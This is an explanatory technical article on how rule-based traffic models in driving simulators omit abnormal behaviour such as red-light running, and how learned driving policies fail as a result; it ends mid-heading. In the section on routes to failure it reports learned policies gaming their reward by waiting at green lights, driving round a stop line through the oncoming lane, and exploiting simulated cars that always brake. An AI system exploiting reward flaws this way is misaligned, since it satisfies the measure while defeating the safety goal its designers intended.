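# How simplified models of other road users make learned driving policies fail on abnormal behaviour

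## Driving policies, simulators and the behaviour gap

A driving policy is the function, now usually learned, that turns what an automated vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path. Engineers call the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle. Developers train and test many policies in simulators, where a traffic model (a set of rules or a second learned program) moves all the other road users, called traffic agents. Simulated cars tend to keep a safe distance, stay in lane and stop at red lights, and simulated pedestrians tend to cross at crossings. People on real roads mostly do so too, but a driver may brake hard for no visible reason or run a red light, and a pedestrian may step out between parked cars. A policy that has encountered only orderly traffic may have no good response. The behaviour gap is the difference between how traffic agents act in simulation and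 how people act on real roads.

### What a policy takes in, puts out and learns from

A driving policy can take raw camera images or laser scans as input, or it can take a map seen from above, produced by separate perception software, that shows the position, size and speed of everything nearby. It can output direct steering, throttle and brake commands, or waypoints for the next few seconds. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that the robotaxi company Motional built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. In nuPlan, the planner, the component that chooses the path, outputs a sequence of future positions and headings, and a separate controller works out how a car could follow them.

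Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set it out, the simplest form (behaviour cloning) starts from N recorded pairs, each a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took in it. Training then makes the average mismatch between policy and human as small as possible:

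L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the policy, θ is its adjustable numbers, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's, for instance as the squared difference between their steering angles. The formula has no term for collisions or for reaching the destination, so the policy scores well when it does what the human did. It can copy only what was recorded, and Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim2Real-AD* that such policies get worse in rare or unseen situations.

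Reinforcement learning trains a policy without human examples. The policy acts, and the simulator returns the next situation and a reward, which might be positive for progress and heavily negative for a collision. Training raises the expected total reward, J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA. More than 80% of them use methods that adjust the policy from experience without learning a model of how the world responds. In a common version, one network picks the actions and another estimates the expected reward. Training makes an action more likely when its result is better than the estimate.

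The traffic model affects reinforcement learning and imitation learning differently. In reinforcement learning, it determines how every other road user moves during training, so the policy is rewarded only for coping with those simulated agents. A policy that imitates real recordings is trained on human traffic, though only from the viewpoint of drivers who handled it well, so the traffic model matters mainly in testing.

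### Why developers simulate traffic at all

A policy that learns by trial and error can cause collisions while it is still learning, so training it on public roads is dangerous. Testing raises the same problem on a larger scale. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence, and the testing exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find.

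A small interview study suggests that industry practice is consistent with this. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Two stressed moving tests into simulation where suitable, because physical tests are costly, slow and potentially hazardous. The interviewees still used physical tests for hardware delays and sensor effects, and valued public roads for interactions that a simulator may represent poorly.

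The strongest reason to simulate driving is that dangerous events are rare on real roads. A simulator can easily repeat such an event a million times, but only if someone has included it. A test fleet would wait months to encounter a driver running a red light, and a simulator whose cars all stop at red will never produce one.

### Open loop, closed loop and the car behind

Suppose a recording shows a human driver approaching a junction at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 12 metres behind at the same speed. The human begins to brake after three seconds. A policy then takes the human's place and brakes immediately, at a moderate 3 metres per second squared.

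In open-loop evaluation, this early braking does not slow the ego vehicle, because the simulator keeps it on the recorded path and scores how far the policy's proposal lies from what the human did. In closed-loop simulation the ego vehicle does slow down, and the outcome depends on how the other road users are simulated. Under log replay they repeat their recorded movements, so the car behind holds its 15 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 1.5t² metres after t seconds and is gone after 2.8 seconds, before the human in the recording braked. The simulator records a rear-end collision that an attentive driver would have avoided by easing off. In reactive traffic, a traffic model controls the follower and responds to the ego vehicle, so the follower can ease off.

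Engineers have run into this artefact repeatedly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes it in the company's simulations of what its software would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. The car behind had not slowed in reality, because the takeover made slowing unnecessary, so its recorded positions could overlap with those of the simulated Waymo vehicle. *scenario.center* (2024), a database of recorded traffic scenes, resolves such conflicts by letting a driver model override the recording.

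How often replay fails depends on how far the ego vehicle strays from the log. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle turns, shifts sideways or changes speed in ways the original driver did not. Replaying the neighbours' recorded motion produced at least one collision with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of these scenes. Because the team selected scenes for conflict, this figure is not a base rate, but it shows that replay is unsuitable once a policy makes its own choices in close traffic.

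The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing can reverse the ranking of two planners. On nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues report that a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 90 out of 100 in open loop, 68 in closed loop with replayed traffic and 67 in closed loop with reactive traffic. A simple rule-based planner scored 30, 73 and 76 in the same tests. The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort and safety margins, and an at-fault collision or a departure from the drivable area can reduce the score for that scene to zero. In closed loop, UrbanDriver's small errors carry it into situations that its training data did not contain, a problem known as distribution shift.

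In that comparison, nuPlan's reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. The rule-based planner follows the same formula, and the benchmark's creators concede that this may favour it. Even in the reactive setting, only the cars react. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements because the creators considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

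### Three gaps between simulator and road

A policy can fail on the road because the images differ from those in the simulator, the car responds differently to the same command, or other people behave differently. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) clearly showed the first two gaps in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, where they drove a small model car and its digital copy round indoor tracks.

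To test the sensor gap, they ran a camera-based policy in a room it had not seen in training. It completed all three runs in the simulated room and failed all three in the real one. It failed all three again when given real camera images with virtual objects pasted in, which points to the images as the cause. To test the dynamics gap, they sent identical steering commands to the simulated and real cars. The real car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. A planner using the simulated radius would plan a turn too tight for the real car. For full-size vehicles, Huang and colleagues list differences in wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delay and tyre grip among the causes of the dynamics gap.

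The third gap arises only when other road users are present. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner trained by imitation, first in replayed traffic and then among reactive agents trained on 1,000 hours of driving logs. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, as the braking example would suggest, although some of the original 60 were not artefacts of replay, because the planner had sat still at a green light. Cases of this passiveness rose from 32 to 124, a larger increase than the 58 fewer collisions could explain. Inspection showed that the planner waited at junctions until the cars around it moved. In replay they always did, because the human driver had pulled away in the recording and traffic had flowed on. The reactive cars did not move off, because they were waiting for the ego vehicle to go first.

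This result comes wholly from simulation. The reactive agents had also learned by imitation and showed the same hesitation, so some of the 124 cases may be standoffs that a human driver would have ended. Still, the replayed traffic hid a fault by supplying a cue that real traffic would not reliably give. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their mapping of the testing literature, call this false confidence, the opposite of a false alarm such as the phantom rear-end crash.

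Better graphics cannot help with these problems. The SimNet planner's input was a schematic view from above, and a sharper view would have shown the same stationary cars. *RECAST* (2026) renders other vehicles convincingly from viewpoints that the original camera never had. Its tests use a car that cuts in, one that approaches head-on and one that stands still facing the ego vehicle, but the experimenters chose those motions, and the rendering method does not predict whether or when a real driver would cut in. Yet Rahmani and colleagues judge that existing simulation tools focus on graphical realism and use simple rules to move their traffic.

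Research also focuses more on perception than on behaviour, though the imbalance is smaller than a first count suggests. Of the 235 studies in the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 84 deal with perception alone and 15 with the behaviour of traffic participants alone. Another 21 combine behaviour with something else, and when the reviewers sorted the studies by specific target instead, 50 aimed at realistic traffic. The terminology is also unsettled. The model-car study uses "behavior gap" for differences in the ego vehicle's own driving, and Huang and colleagues divide the whole problem into sensing, dynamics, route layout and scene complexity, with no separate category for how other people act.

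### What counts as abnormal

Abnormal behaviour is behaviour that a given traffic model never or almost never produces, whether or not it breaks a traffic rule. The definition is deliberately relative to the model, and three cases illustrate the effect of this choice.

A driver who stops abruptly because a child has run into the road is acting lawfully and as any instructor would demand, but the stop is abnormal relative to a model built only on the IDM formula. An IDM car brakes for the vehicle ahead of it, so in a clear lane it has nothing to brake for. To study hard braking in a two-car simulation, *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) had to script the leader's braking. The follower, an IDM car with default settings, never hit the leader because those settings keep very large gaps. The paper then sampled drivers from timid to aggressive to obtain the short gaps found in real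 data. Tailgating is therefore abnormal relative to the default settings but ordinary relative to the sampled drivers, although both use the same formula.

Karnchanachari and colleagues mention a local custom in Pittsburgh, where the first driver turning left often goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green, against the usual rule on giving way. This happens every day there, so it is normal in a replayed Pittsburgh log but abnormal relative to a traffic model whose cars always yield as the rule requires.

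Running a red light is illegal everywhere, and it is abnormal relative to any model whose cars obey every signal. Using recorded traffic does not automatically solve this. nuPlan's labelling system infers that a light is green when it finds vehicles moving through the junction in the direction that light controls. If the system used only this rule, a car that ran a red light could cause it to label the light green, and the data would then show the violation as an ordinary crossing.

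Rare, illegal and unmodelled are therefore separate properties. A jam that halts every lane may be rare on a particular road, yet car-following formulas reproduce jams well. Driving slightly over the limit is illegal but common. Only the third property concerns what a policy could have met in simulated training, and developers can change it. If they make one traffic agent in fifty ignore red lights, running a red light is no longer abnormal relative to that model. However, "almost never" has no natural threshold. Reinforcement learning maximises an average, and an event that occurs in one episode in a million barely changes that average unless its penalty is enormous.

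## Rule-based models of drivers and pedestrians

Many simulated cars follow formulas that physicists developed to study traffic jams. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Lane changes, junctions, signals and pedestrians each need an additional rule.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, give a car's acceleration as

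dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed and s is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead. With an empty road in front, the last term vanishes: the car pulls away at acceleration a, which tapers to zero as v approaches the desired speed v₀. The last term does the braking. It compares the actual gap with a desired gap,

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where Δv is the closing speed, the car's own speed minus its leader's. The desired gap therefore grows with speed, and grows a good deal more when the car is catching up.

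The model is appealing largely because each of its six parameters has a plain meaning. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) proposes the values below, with one set for each style of driver.

| Parameter | Meaning | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h | 100 km/h | 140 km/h |
| T | desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
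| s₀ | minimum gap at a standstill | 2 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| δ | how late the acceleration tapers off | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For example, a car may follow a leader at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its driver would prefer 30 m/s. If T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m and δ = 4, the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m, since both cars travel at the same speed and Δv is zero. The car settles farther back than this because (20/30)⁴ is about 0.198, which leaves an acceleration of 0.802a towards the desired speed that the braking term has to cancel. The two balance when (32/s)² = 0.802, so s = 32/√0.802, or about 35.7 m. At the same 20 m/s, the timid driver in the table settles at about 47 m and the aggressive one at about 22 m.

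If the leader's speed drops to 15 m/s while the gap is still 35.7 m, the desired gap with the normal driver's a and b rises from 32 to 62 m, and the follower brakes at 3.1 m/s². If the leader slowed to 10 m/s instead, the follower would brake at about 8 m/s², close to the limit of a car on a dry road.

The approach to a stationary obstacle shows why the model almost never crashes. Treiber and colleagues derive that, at high closing speeds, the braking is roughly the square of the deceleration needed to stop in time, divided by the comfortable deceleration b. At 20 m/s with 100 m to go, the car needs 2 m/s² and applies that amount. With 50 m to go, it needs 4 m/s² and applies 8 m/s². It brakes harder than necessary until the situation is under control, then eases back towards the comfortable rate. IDM cars therefore brake hard whenever an object in their own lane requires it.

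### Changing lanes, entering junctions and stopping at lights

The IDM describes a single lane. Simulators often add MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes") to decide when a car should leave its lane. MOBIL reuses the car-following formula to calculate each affected car's current acceleration and the acceleration it would have after the change, and then checks two conditions.

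The safety condition protects the car that would end up behind, the new follower. After the change, the formula must not require it to brake harder than a limit b_safe, which Kesting and colleagues put at about 4 m/s². The incentive condition asks whether the change is worthwhile. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) writes it as

ã_c − a_c + p (ã_n − a_n + ã_o − a_o) > Δa_th

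The subscripts stand for the car that may change lanes (c), its new follower (n) and its old follower (o), and a tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes that would bring only a trivial gain. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to the effect on the other two drivers, and at p = 0 the driver considers only their own gain.

Suppose a car stuck behind a lorry would gain 0.9 m/s² by changing lane. The new follower would have to brake at 1.5 m/s², and the old follower would gain 0.3 m/s². The safety condition holds, since 1.5 m/s² is below the limit of 4 m/s². With a politeness factor p of 0.5, the sum is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 m/s², which exceeds a threshold of 0.1 m/s², so the car changes lane. With p = 1, the sum is −0.3 m/s² and the car stays in its lane. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, politeness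 also lets a pushy driver induce a slower one ahead to move out of the way.

MOBIL thus excludes cut-ins that force the vehicle behind into an emergency stop. Kesting and colleagues note that lane changes cannot cause crashes as long as the car-following model is itself crash-free. That guarantee depends on the vehicle behind braking as the model predicts, which an ego vehicle under a learned policy may not do.

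At a junction without lights, a car on the minor road has to pick a gap in the priority traffic. Under a gap-acceptance rule, it goes if the next priority car will take longer to arrive than the waiting car needs to cross, plus a safety margin. If crossing takes 3 seconds and the margin is 1 second, the gap must be longer than 4 seconds. A priority car travelling at 15 m/s arrives in 5 seconds from 75 m away, so the waiting car goes. From 45 m away it arrives in 3 seconds, so the waiting car stays. The simulator supplies the exact distance and speed, so the waiting driver never misjudges an approaching motorcycle or overlooks one behind a windscreen pillar.

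The IDM needs little added to handle traffic lights, because it can treat a red light as a stopped car. The simulator in *Lightweight Joint Simulation of Vehicular Mobility and Communication with LIMoSim* (2017) does this for both yellow and red lights. Kesting and colleagues add a rule for when the light turns from green to yellow. The car stops if it can do so without braking harder than b_safe, and otherwise ignores the light. In their example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 m from the line, and the IDM gives an initial deceleration of 3.6 m/s². The car therefore stops if b_safe is 4 m/s² but drives on if it is 2 m/s².

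The second setting can produce a small violation. The car needs 3.6 seconds to reach the line, so if the amber lasts 3 seconds and the model does not re-evaluate the decision to continue, the car crosses 0.6 seconds after the light turns red. But no setting of b_safe makes a car drive through a light that was already red when the driver could comfortably have stopped.

### Pedestrians

The simplest way to handle pedestrians is to leave them out of the simulation. A simulator can also move each pedestrian along a fixed path at a constant speed, regardless of traffic. Under slightly more detailed crossing-only rules, pedestrians stay on the pavement and enter the road only at marked crossings, when the signal or a gap in traffic allows. Log replay, which Karnchanachari and colleagues chose for nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists, reproduces any jaywalking in the recording, but the recorded person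 cannot hesitate or step back when the ego vehicle arrives sooner than the original car did.

The classic formula for walking is the social force model. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces acted on them:

change in velocity = (v⁰e − v)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from borders + attractions + fluctuations

The first term of the social force model returns a walker to a desired speed v⁰ in the direction e of the next waypoint, with a relaxation time τ of half a second. Desired speeds average 1.34 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s. Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance and is halved for anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view. In simulation, walkers going the same way formed lanes on a crowded walkway, and opposing groups took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do.

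Those successes concern crowds, and the model has no term for a moving car. Helbing and Molnár also include streets among the borders that repel a walker. With their values, the repulsion at distance r is 50 e^(−r/0.2) m/s², while the acceleration towards the goal from a standstill is 1.34/0.5 = 2.68 m/s². The two balance at about 0.6 m. If the kerb counts as a border, a simulated pedestrian whose goal is the far side of the road therefore stops that far short of the kerb and stays there, unless the modeller has left an opening at a crossing.

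The fluctuation term could in principle push a simulated pedestrian off the pavement into the road. Helbing and Molnár intended it to cover, among other things, "accidental or deliberate deviations from the usual rules of motion", but left it out of their simulations for simplicity. Even if they had included it, random fluctuations would poorly imitate a person who decides to run across the road to catch a bus.

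### What the formulas were fitted to

All of these models have some basis in measurement. Treiber and colleagues studied about 100 traffic breakdowns on German motorways, using one-minute averages from detectors in the road. To test the IDM, they simulated a section of up to 13 km using only the flows and speeds measured at its two ends, and checked whether the right kind of congestion formed in between. Qualitatively it did, even though every simulated vehicle was identical and they varied only the time gap T from one case to the next. Simulated jams also moved backwards at about 15 km/h, as real ones do.

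This is a strong result for a formula with six parameters, but it is evidence about traffic as a whole and provides little evidence about any one driver. At the fitted acceleration of 0.73 m/s², a car would take 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, while a car of average power can do it in 10 to 20. Treiber and colleagues defend the value as typical of everyday driving but acknowledge that closer numerical agreement would require several types of driver.

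Fitting of this sort loses unusual behaviour at more than one stage, starting with the data. If thirty cars pass a detector in a minute, 29 of them at 30 m/s and one braking through 10 m/s, the average speed is 29.3 m/s, which barely shows the emergency. Trajectories of individual vehicles would preserve it, but the fit then selects parameter values that suit most of the data. A driver who keeps a 1.5-second gap on 999 occasions and a 0.3-second gap on one has a mean gap of 1.499 seconds. More data of the same kind makes that mean more certain without recovering the short gap. Finally, the IDM is deterministic, so a given driver always responds the same way in a given situation.

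There may be too little data on rare manoeuvres to fit a model to them. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found too few lane changes in highD, a dataset of motorway trajectories, to estimate MOBIL's parameters reliably, so it used standard values from the literature. Abnormal behaviour such as running a red light is much rarer than an ordinary lane change.

Modellers can restore some variety by giving each agent its own parameters. Kesting and colleagues suggest drawing them uniformly within 20% of the average for the driver's class. This gives normal drivers time gaps T between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, and aggressive drivers gaps of at least 0.8 seconds. Real drivers go outside these limits. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing later noted in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) that people frequently drive at gaps well under a second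 without crashing.

The same three physicists also modelled how a driver's behaviour changes over time. In their 2008 model, a driver's desired time gap rises by up to 80% after some time in a jam, with an adjustment time of about five minutes. They call this frustration, but it makes the driver keep further back.

### What the rules cannot produce

The IDM produces no unprovoked braking because, without a leader, the gap term in its equation is zero and the remaining free-road term is positive below the desired speed. The original formula had one exception, when the desired speed suddenly dropped below the car's current speed, for example at a speed-limit sign. At twice the desired speed, the formula returned an acceleration of −15a, which for the normal driver means braking at 21 m/s², more than tyres can deliver. In 2008, Kesting and colleagues replaced the free-road term so that this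 braking never exceeds the comfortable rate b. The change is sensible for motorway studies, but it removed the only way the formula could produce a hard stop on an empty road.

The IDM also handles merging traffic poorly, because its only input about other cars is the leader in its own lane. A human driver who sees another car indicating or drifting towards the lane marking will often slow down early. The IDM car doesn't respond until the other vehicle counts as its leader, and then it brakes too hard. In the 2009 paper, a car merges 10 m ahead of another while both are travelling at 80 km/h, so the gap is short but not shrinking. The unmodified formula gives a deceleration of about 16 m/s², and the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², the most that the paper treats as physically possible.

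Kesting and colleagues trace this to the assumptions behind the braking term, which keeps the car safe even if its leader suddenly makes a full emergency stop. Human drivers instead rely on the car in front not braking violently without a reason, and Kesting and colleagues note that this judgement is normally correct. The improved model, intended for adaptive cruise control, assumes that the leader's acceleration will stay constant for a few seconds, and it brakes at no more than 2 m/s² in the same merge.

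An IDM driver also cannot be distracted. The program recalculates the acceleration every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds from exact values, with no delay for the second or so a person takes to notice and react. Someone who glances at a phone for two seconds at 20 m/s covers 40 m, more than the equilibrium gap in the worked example. A modeller could add a delay or temporarily freeze the inputs, but the resulting crashes would be hard to interpret. Kesting and colleagues wrote in their 2008 review that traditional traffic models represent drivers as rational and programmed to avoid collisions, and that when collisions occur anyway through numerical or kinematic quirks, they "do not have explanatory or predictive power". Simulating safety would require a model of human perception, including its weaknesses, and no general approach existed at the time.

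Red-light running and mid-block crossing are absent because of added rules, not because the car-following equations rule them out. Modellers place an imaginary car at the stop line or draw the pedestrian's route along the pavement, and these rules are easy to switch off. Speeding is even easier to include. Kesting and colleagues suggest giving aggressive drivers a "disobedience factor" that raises their desired speed above the limit.

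### Defaults in four simulators

SUMO, an open-source simulator for whole road networks, predates the current interest in learned driving. Its standard car-following rule is the Krauss model. *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) places this in the same family as the older Gipps model, in which a driver picks a speed that still allows a safe stop. The other three simulators in the table are CARLA, whose Traffic Manager module moves the cars; MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator for reinforcement learning introduced in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021); and nuPlan in its reactive mode.

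| Simulator | How other cars move | Signals and priority | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Krauss model | Cars give way as required and brake hard for a red light | Wait at red unless a setting says otherwise |
| CARLA | Rules in the Traffic Manager | User can set each car's chance of running a light or sign | User can set how often cars ignore them |
| MetaDrive (2021) | IDM plus a lane-change rule; log replay also available | Traffic lights come as an optional module | Not among the four basic modules |
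| nuPlan | IDM along the lane centre line | Light states inferred from recorded traffic | Replayed from the log |

SUMO is the strictest of the four. According to its documentation, quoted in the blog post *TraCI SpeedMode* (2018), when an outside program sets a vehicle's speed, SUMO by default still caps it at the safe speed calculated by the car-following model and makes the vehicle give way and brake for red lights. Researchers can use the same speed command to connect a learned policy to SUMO. Unless they disable the checks, the simulator will silently correct some of the policy's mistakes.

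SUMO users can configure vehicles to break traffic rules. The documentation lists settings that make a car ignore a red light, disregard approaching traffic with a given probability, or accept a time margin below one second at a junction without priority. It presents these settings as possible causes of collisions, to help users find out why their simulation is producing them. Pedestrians have a similar setting, which Jakob explained to a user of the project's mailing list in *Pedestrian Collision in SUMO* (2020). He warned, however, that vehicles will still always try to brake for a pedestrian who walks against the light.

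CARLA makes misbehaviour easier to obtain. Its source code stores a separate percentage for each vehicle for running lights, running signs, ignoring pedestrians and ignoring other vehicles. The tutorial for version 0.9.16, *Traffic manager*, gives every car a random chance of between 0 and 50% of ignoring traffic lights. If a developer copies that example, the average driver ignores one light in four, a rate chosen to demonstrate the setting. A developer who wants a realistic rate has to find it elsewhere, and also has to decide how such a driver behaves, because the percentage determines only whether a car ignores the light and doesn't make the driver speed up for the amber, brake too late or look at a phone.

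## How training makes a policy depend on the traffic model

When a developer sets the chance that a car in the CARLA simulator ignores a red light, that number becomes part of the problem the policy learns to solve. If the chance is zero, training does not reward the policy for preparing for a driver who runs the light.

### The problem in symbols

At each time step the world is in some state s, which covers where everyone is, how fast they are moving and what the signals show. The ego vehicle takes an action a, the other road users take actions u, and physics determines the next state:

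s′ = f(s, a, u), with u ~ μ(u | s)

The second part means that other road users act at random, with probabilities μ that depend on the situation. In a simulator, these probabilities come from the traffic model (μ_sim). On the road, they come from people's actual behaviour (μ_real). To isolate the difference in behaviour, we assume that everything else, including tyre grip and the reward, is the same in the simulator and on the road.

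Let J(π, μ) be the expected total reward of a policy π among road users who behave according to μ. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π_sim that makes J(π, μ_sim) as large as possible. After deployment, that policy earns J(π_sim, μ_real) instead. Its loss is the shortfall from the best policy for real traffic:

loss = max_π J(π, μ_real) − J(π_sim, μ_real)

The loss is zero whenever π_sim is also the best policy for real traffic. A traffic model can therefore contain many errors without causing any loss, as long as they do not change what the ego vehicle should do.

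### The simulation lemma

A standard result from 2002, the simulation lemma, limits how far the value of a policy can differ between two such worlds. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the expected total reward of one fixed policy, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. The two worlds must share their states, actions and discount factor, and the error limits must hold in every state, even those the policy never enters. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in the wrong world loses at most twice this bound, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the policy that training selects and underestimate the value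 of the one it should have selected.

If the behaviour gap is the only difference between the simulator and reality, ε_R is zero. Suppose people commit some violation with probability p per time step and simulated drivers never do. The simulator's probability is then p too low for the violation and p too high for compliance, so ε_T = 2p. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version of the bound that explicitly shows it also grows in proportion to the largest reward or cost.

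If a collision carries a penalty of 100,000 units, p is one in a million, and γ is 0.99 (so roughly the next 100 steps count), the bound is 990 units, or 1,980 after doubling. But a collision that ends the drive can happen only once, so the expected penalty from these violations is at most about 10 units (100 steps × one in a million × 100,000). The bound is so much larger because it allows one mispredicted step to bring the maximum penalty at every later step as well. Lobel and Parr derive a tighter bound and prove that no general bound can improve on it, but for small errors the two are almost equal.

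The bound is looser still because it uses the worst state. A real car 10 m from a red light and still travelling at 15 m/s will almost certainly cross the line, whereas an IDM car would brake as hard as the simulator allows. The real and simulated outcomes in that state disagree completely, so ε_T reaches its maximum of 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the original bound is then 9,900, although no policy can earn more than 100. The lemma shows that a nearly perfect traffic model is safe to train on, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether a model that omits red-light running is good enough.

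### Three routes to failure

A policy's score in training depends only on the situations it meets there. If no simulated car ever runs a red light, the policy's response to such a car never affects its score, so training cannot improve that response. The network still produces an action when it meets such a car, but that action depends on its random starting weights and on how it extrapolates from similar scenes.

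Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, may have seen this effect in simulation. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, and then tested them in CARLA. The policy stopped halfway through some tight turns although it had room to finish, and the researchers suspect training had not included such turns. Their example concerns road layout, but an unfamiliar manoeuvre by another driver raises the same problem.

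Adding a few violations may not be enough. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse training in which only a small share ρ of the samples carries information about safety. Training uses all the samples to estimate which direction to adjust the policy in, and the uninformative ones add noise. Under an independence assumption that they consider plausible early in training, the variance of this estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the calculation ignored those samples. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large.

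**Agents that always yield.** Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in a side road while an IDM car with the normal settings approaches at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle pulls out 30 m ahead of it at 5 m/s. The IDM formula makes the other car brake at about 6 m/s², which prevents a collision, and the ego vehicle earns a slightly higher reward for saving a few seconds. Training therefore makes pulling out more likely, and the policy can then try smaller gaps. On a real road, a driver who looked away for three seconds would hit the ego vehicle if it kept to 5 m/s.

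*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies can learn to exploit IDM traffic in this way. Sisask and colleagues report that, among other faults, their own policies relied too much on other vehicles cooperating. In CARLA, their policy would try to pass a car while another was approaching, and it and the approaching car would both brake and stay stuck. In 11% of the 56 failures they examined in a second simulator, Waymax, the ego vehicle had moved into the lane of another vehicle, which then hit it. The other cars in Waymax followed the IDM, which does not respond to a vehicle alongside, while the copies of the policy that served as traffic in training could respond.

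Policies learn to exploit other loopholes just as readily. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed that a policy trained in CARLA with a popular reward sometimes waited at green lights, because it earned reward for standing still at red and the light would soon turn red again. Sisask and colleagues penalised their policies for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the entry lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the policy had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. These policies exploited flaws in the reward, but a policy can exploit simulated cars that always brake in time in the same way.

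At a green light, a policy could check the light, the crossing traffic or both. If every simulated car stops at red, a policy that checks only the light gets the same reward as one that checks both, so training does not reward the policy for also checking the traffic. The light is also easier to use because it has only a few possible states, whereas judging whether a car will stop requires its distance, speed and braking.

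This is an instance of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that copies the driver may learn to brake only when the light is on. Such a policy scores well on recordings but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that the hazard on the road is a common cause of both the braking and the light. At a junction, the common cause is the signal controller, which shows green to the ego vehicle and red to the crossing traffic.

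De Haan and colleagues cite similar evidence from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. When the policy also received the car's past positions, it predicted held-out driving data better but drove only about half as far (145 versus 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

Developers can deliberately make a cue unreliable. Sisask and colleagues switched off all the traffic lights in half of their training episodes. In the rest, each light started in a random state and changed at random times, so crossing directions could presumably show green together. A policy that relied on green alone would have crashed in training.

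A crash with a car that has run a red light could fit any of these explanations. Changing one thing at a time can help to separate them:

| Route | What to change | What to keep the same | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State absent from training | Random starting weights, by training several copies | Traffic model, reward and test scene | The copies act alike in ordinary scenes but differently in this one |
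| Agents that always yield | The other car holds its speed once the ego vehicle commits to a manoeuvre | Everything up to that moment | A collision that only the other car's braking had prevented |
| Cue that never fails | The ego vehicle's light, from green to off | A crossing car that is visibly not stopping | The ego vehicle brakes when the light is off but not when it is green |

Sisask and colleagues ran a test of the last kind on stop lines. They set up 63 scenes in which two cars would collide if neither slowed, one of them behind a stop line. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one scene. The policy was evidently not using the line, and its reward had not required it to.

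Copies that agree may share the same mistake. The light test works only if training included unlit signals, because otherwise the unlit signal is itself unfamiliar to the policy.

### What slowing at a junction is worth

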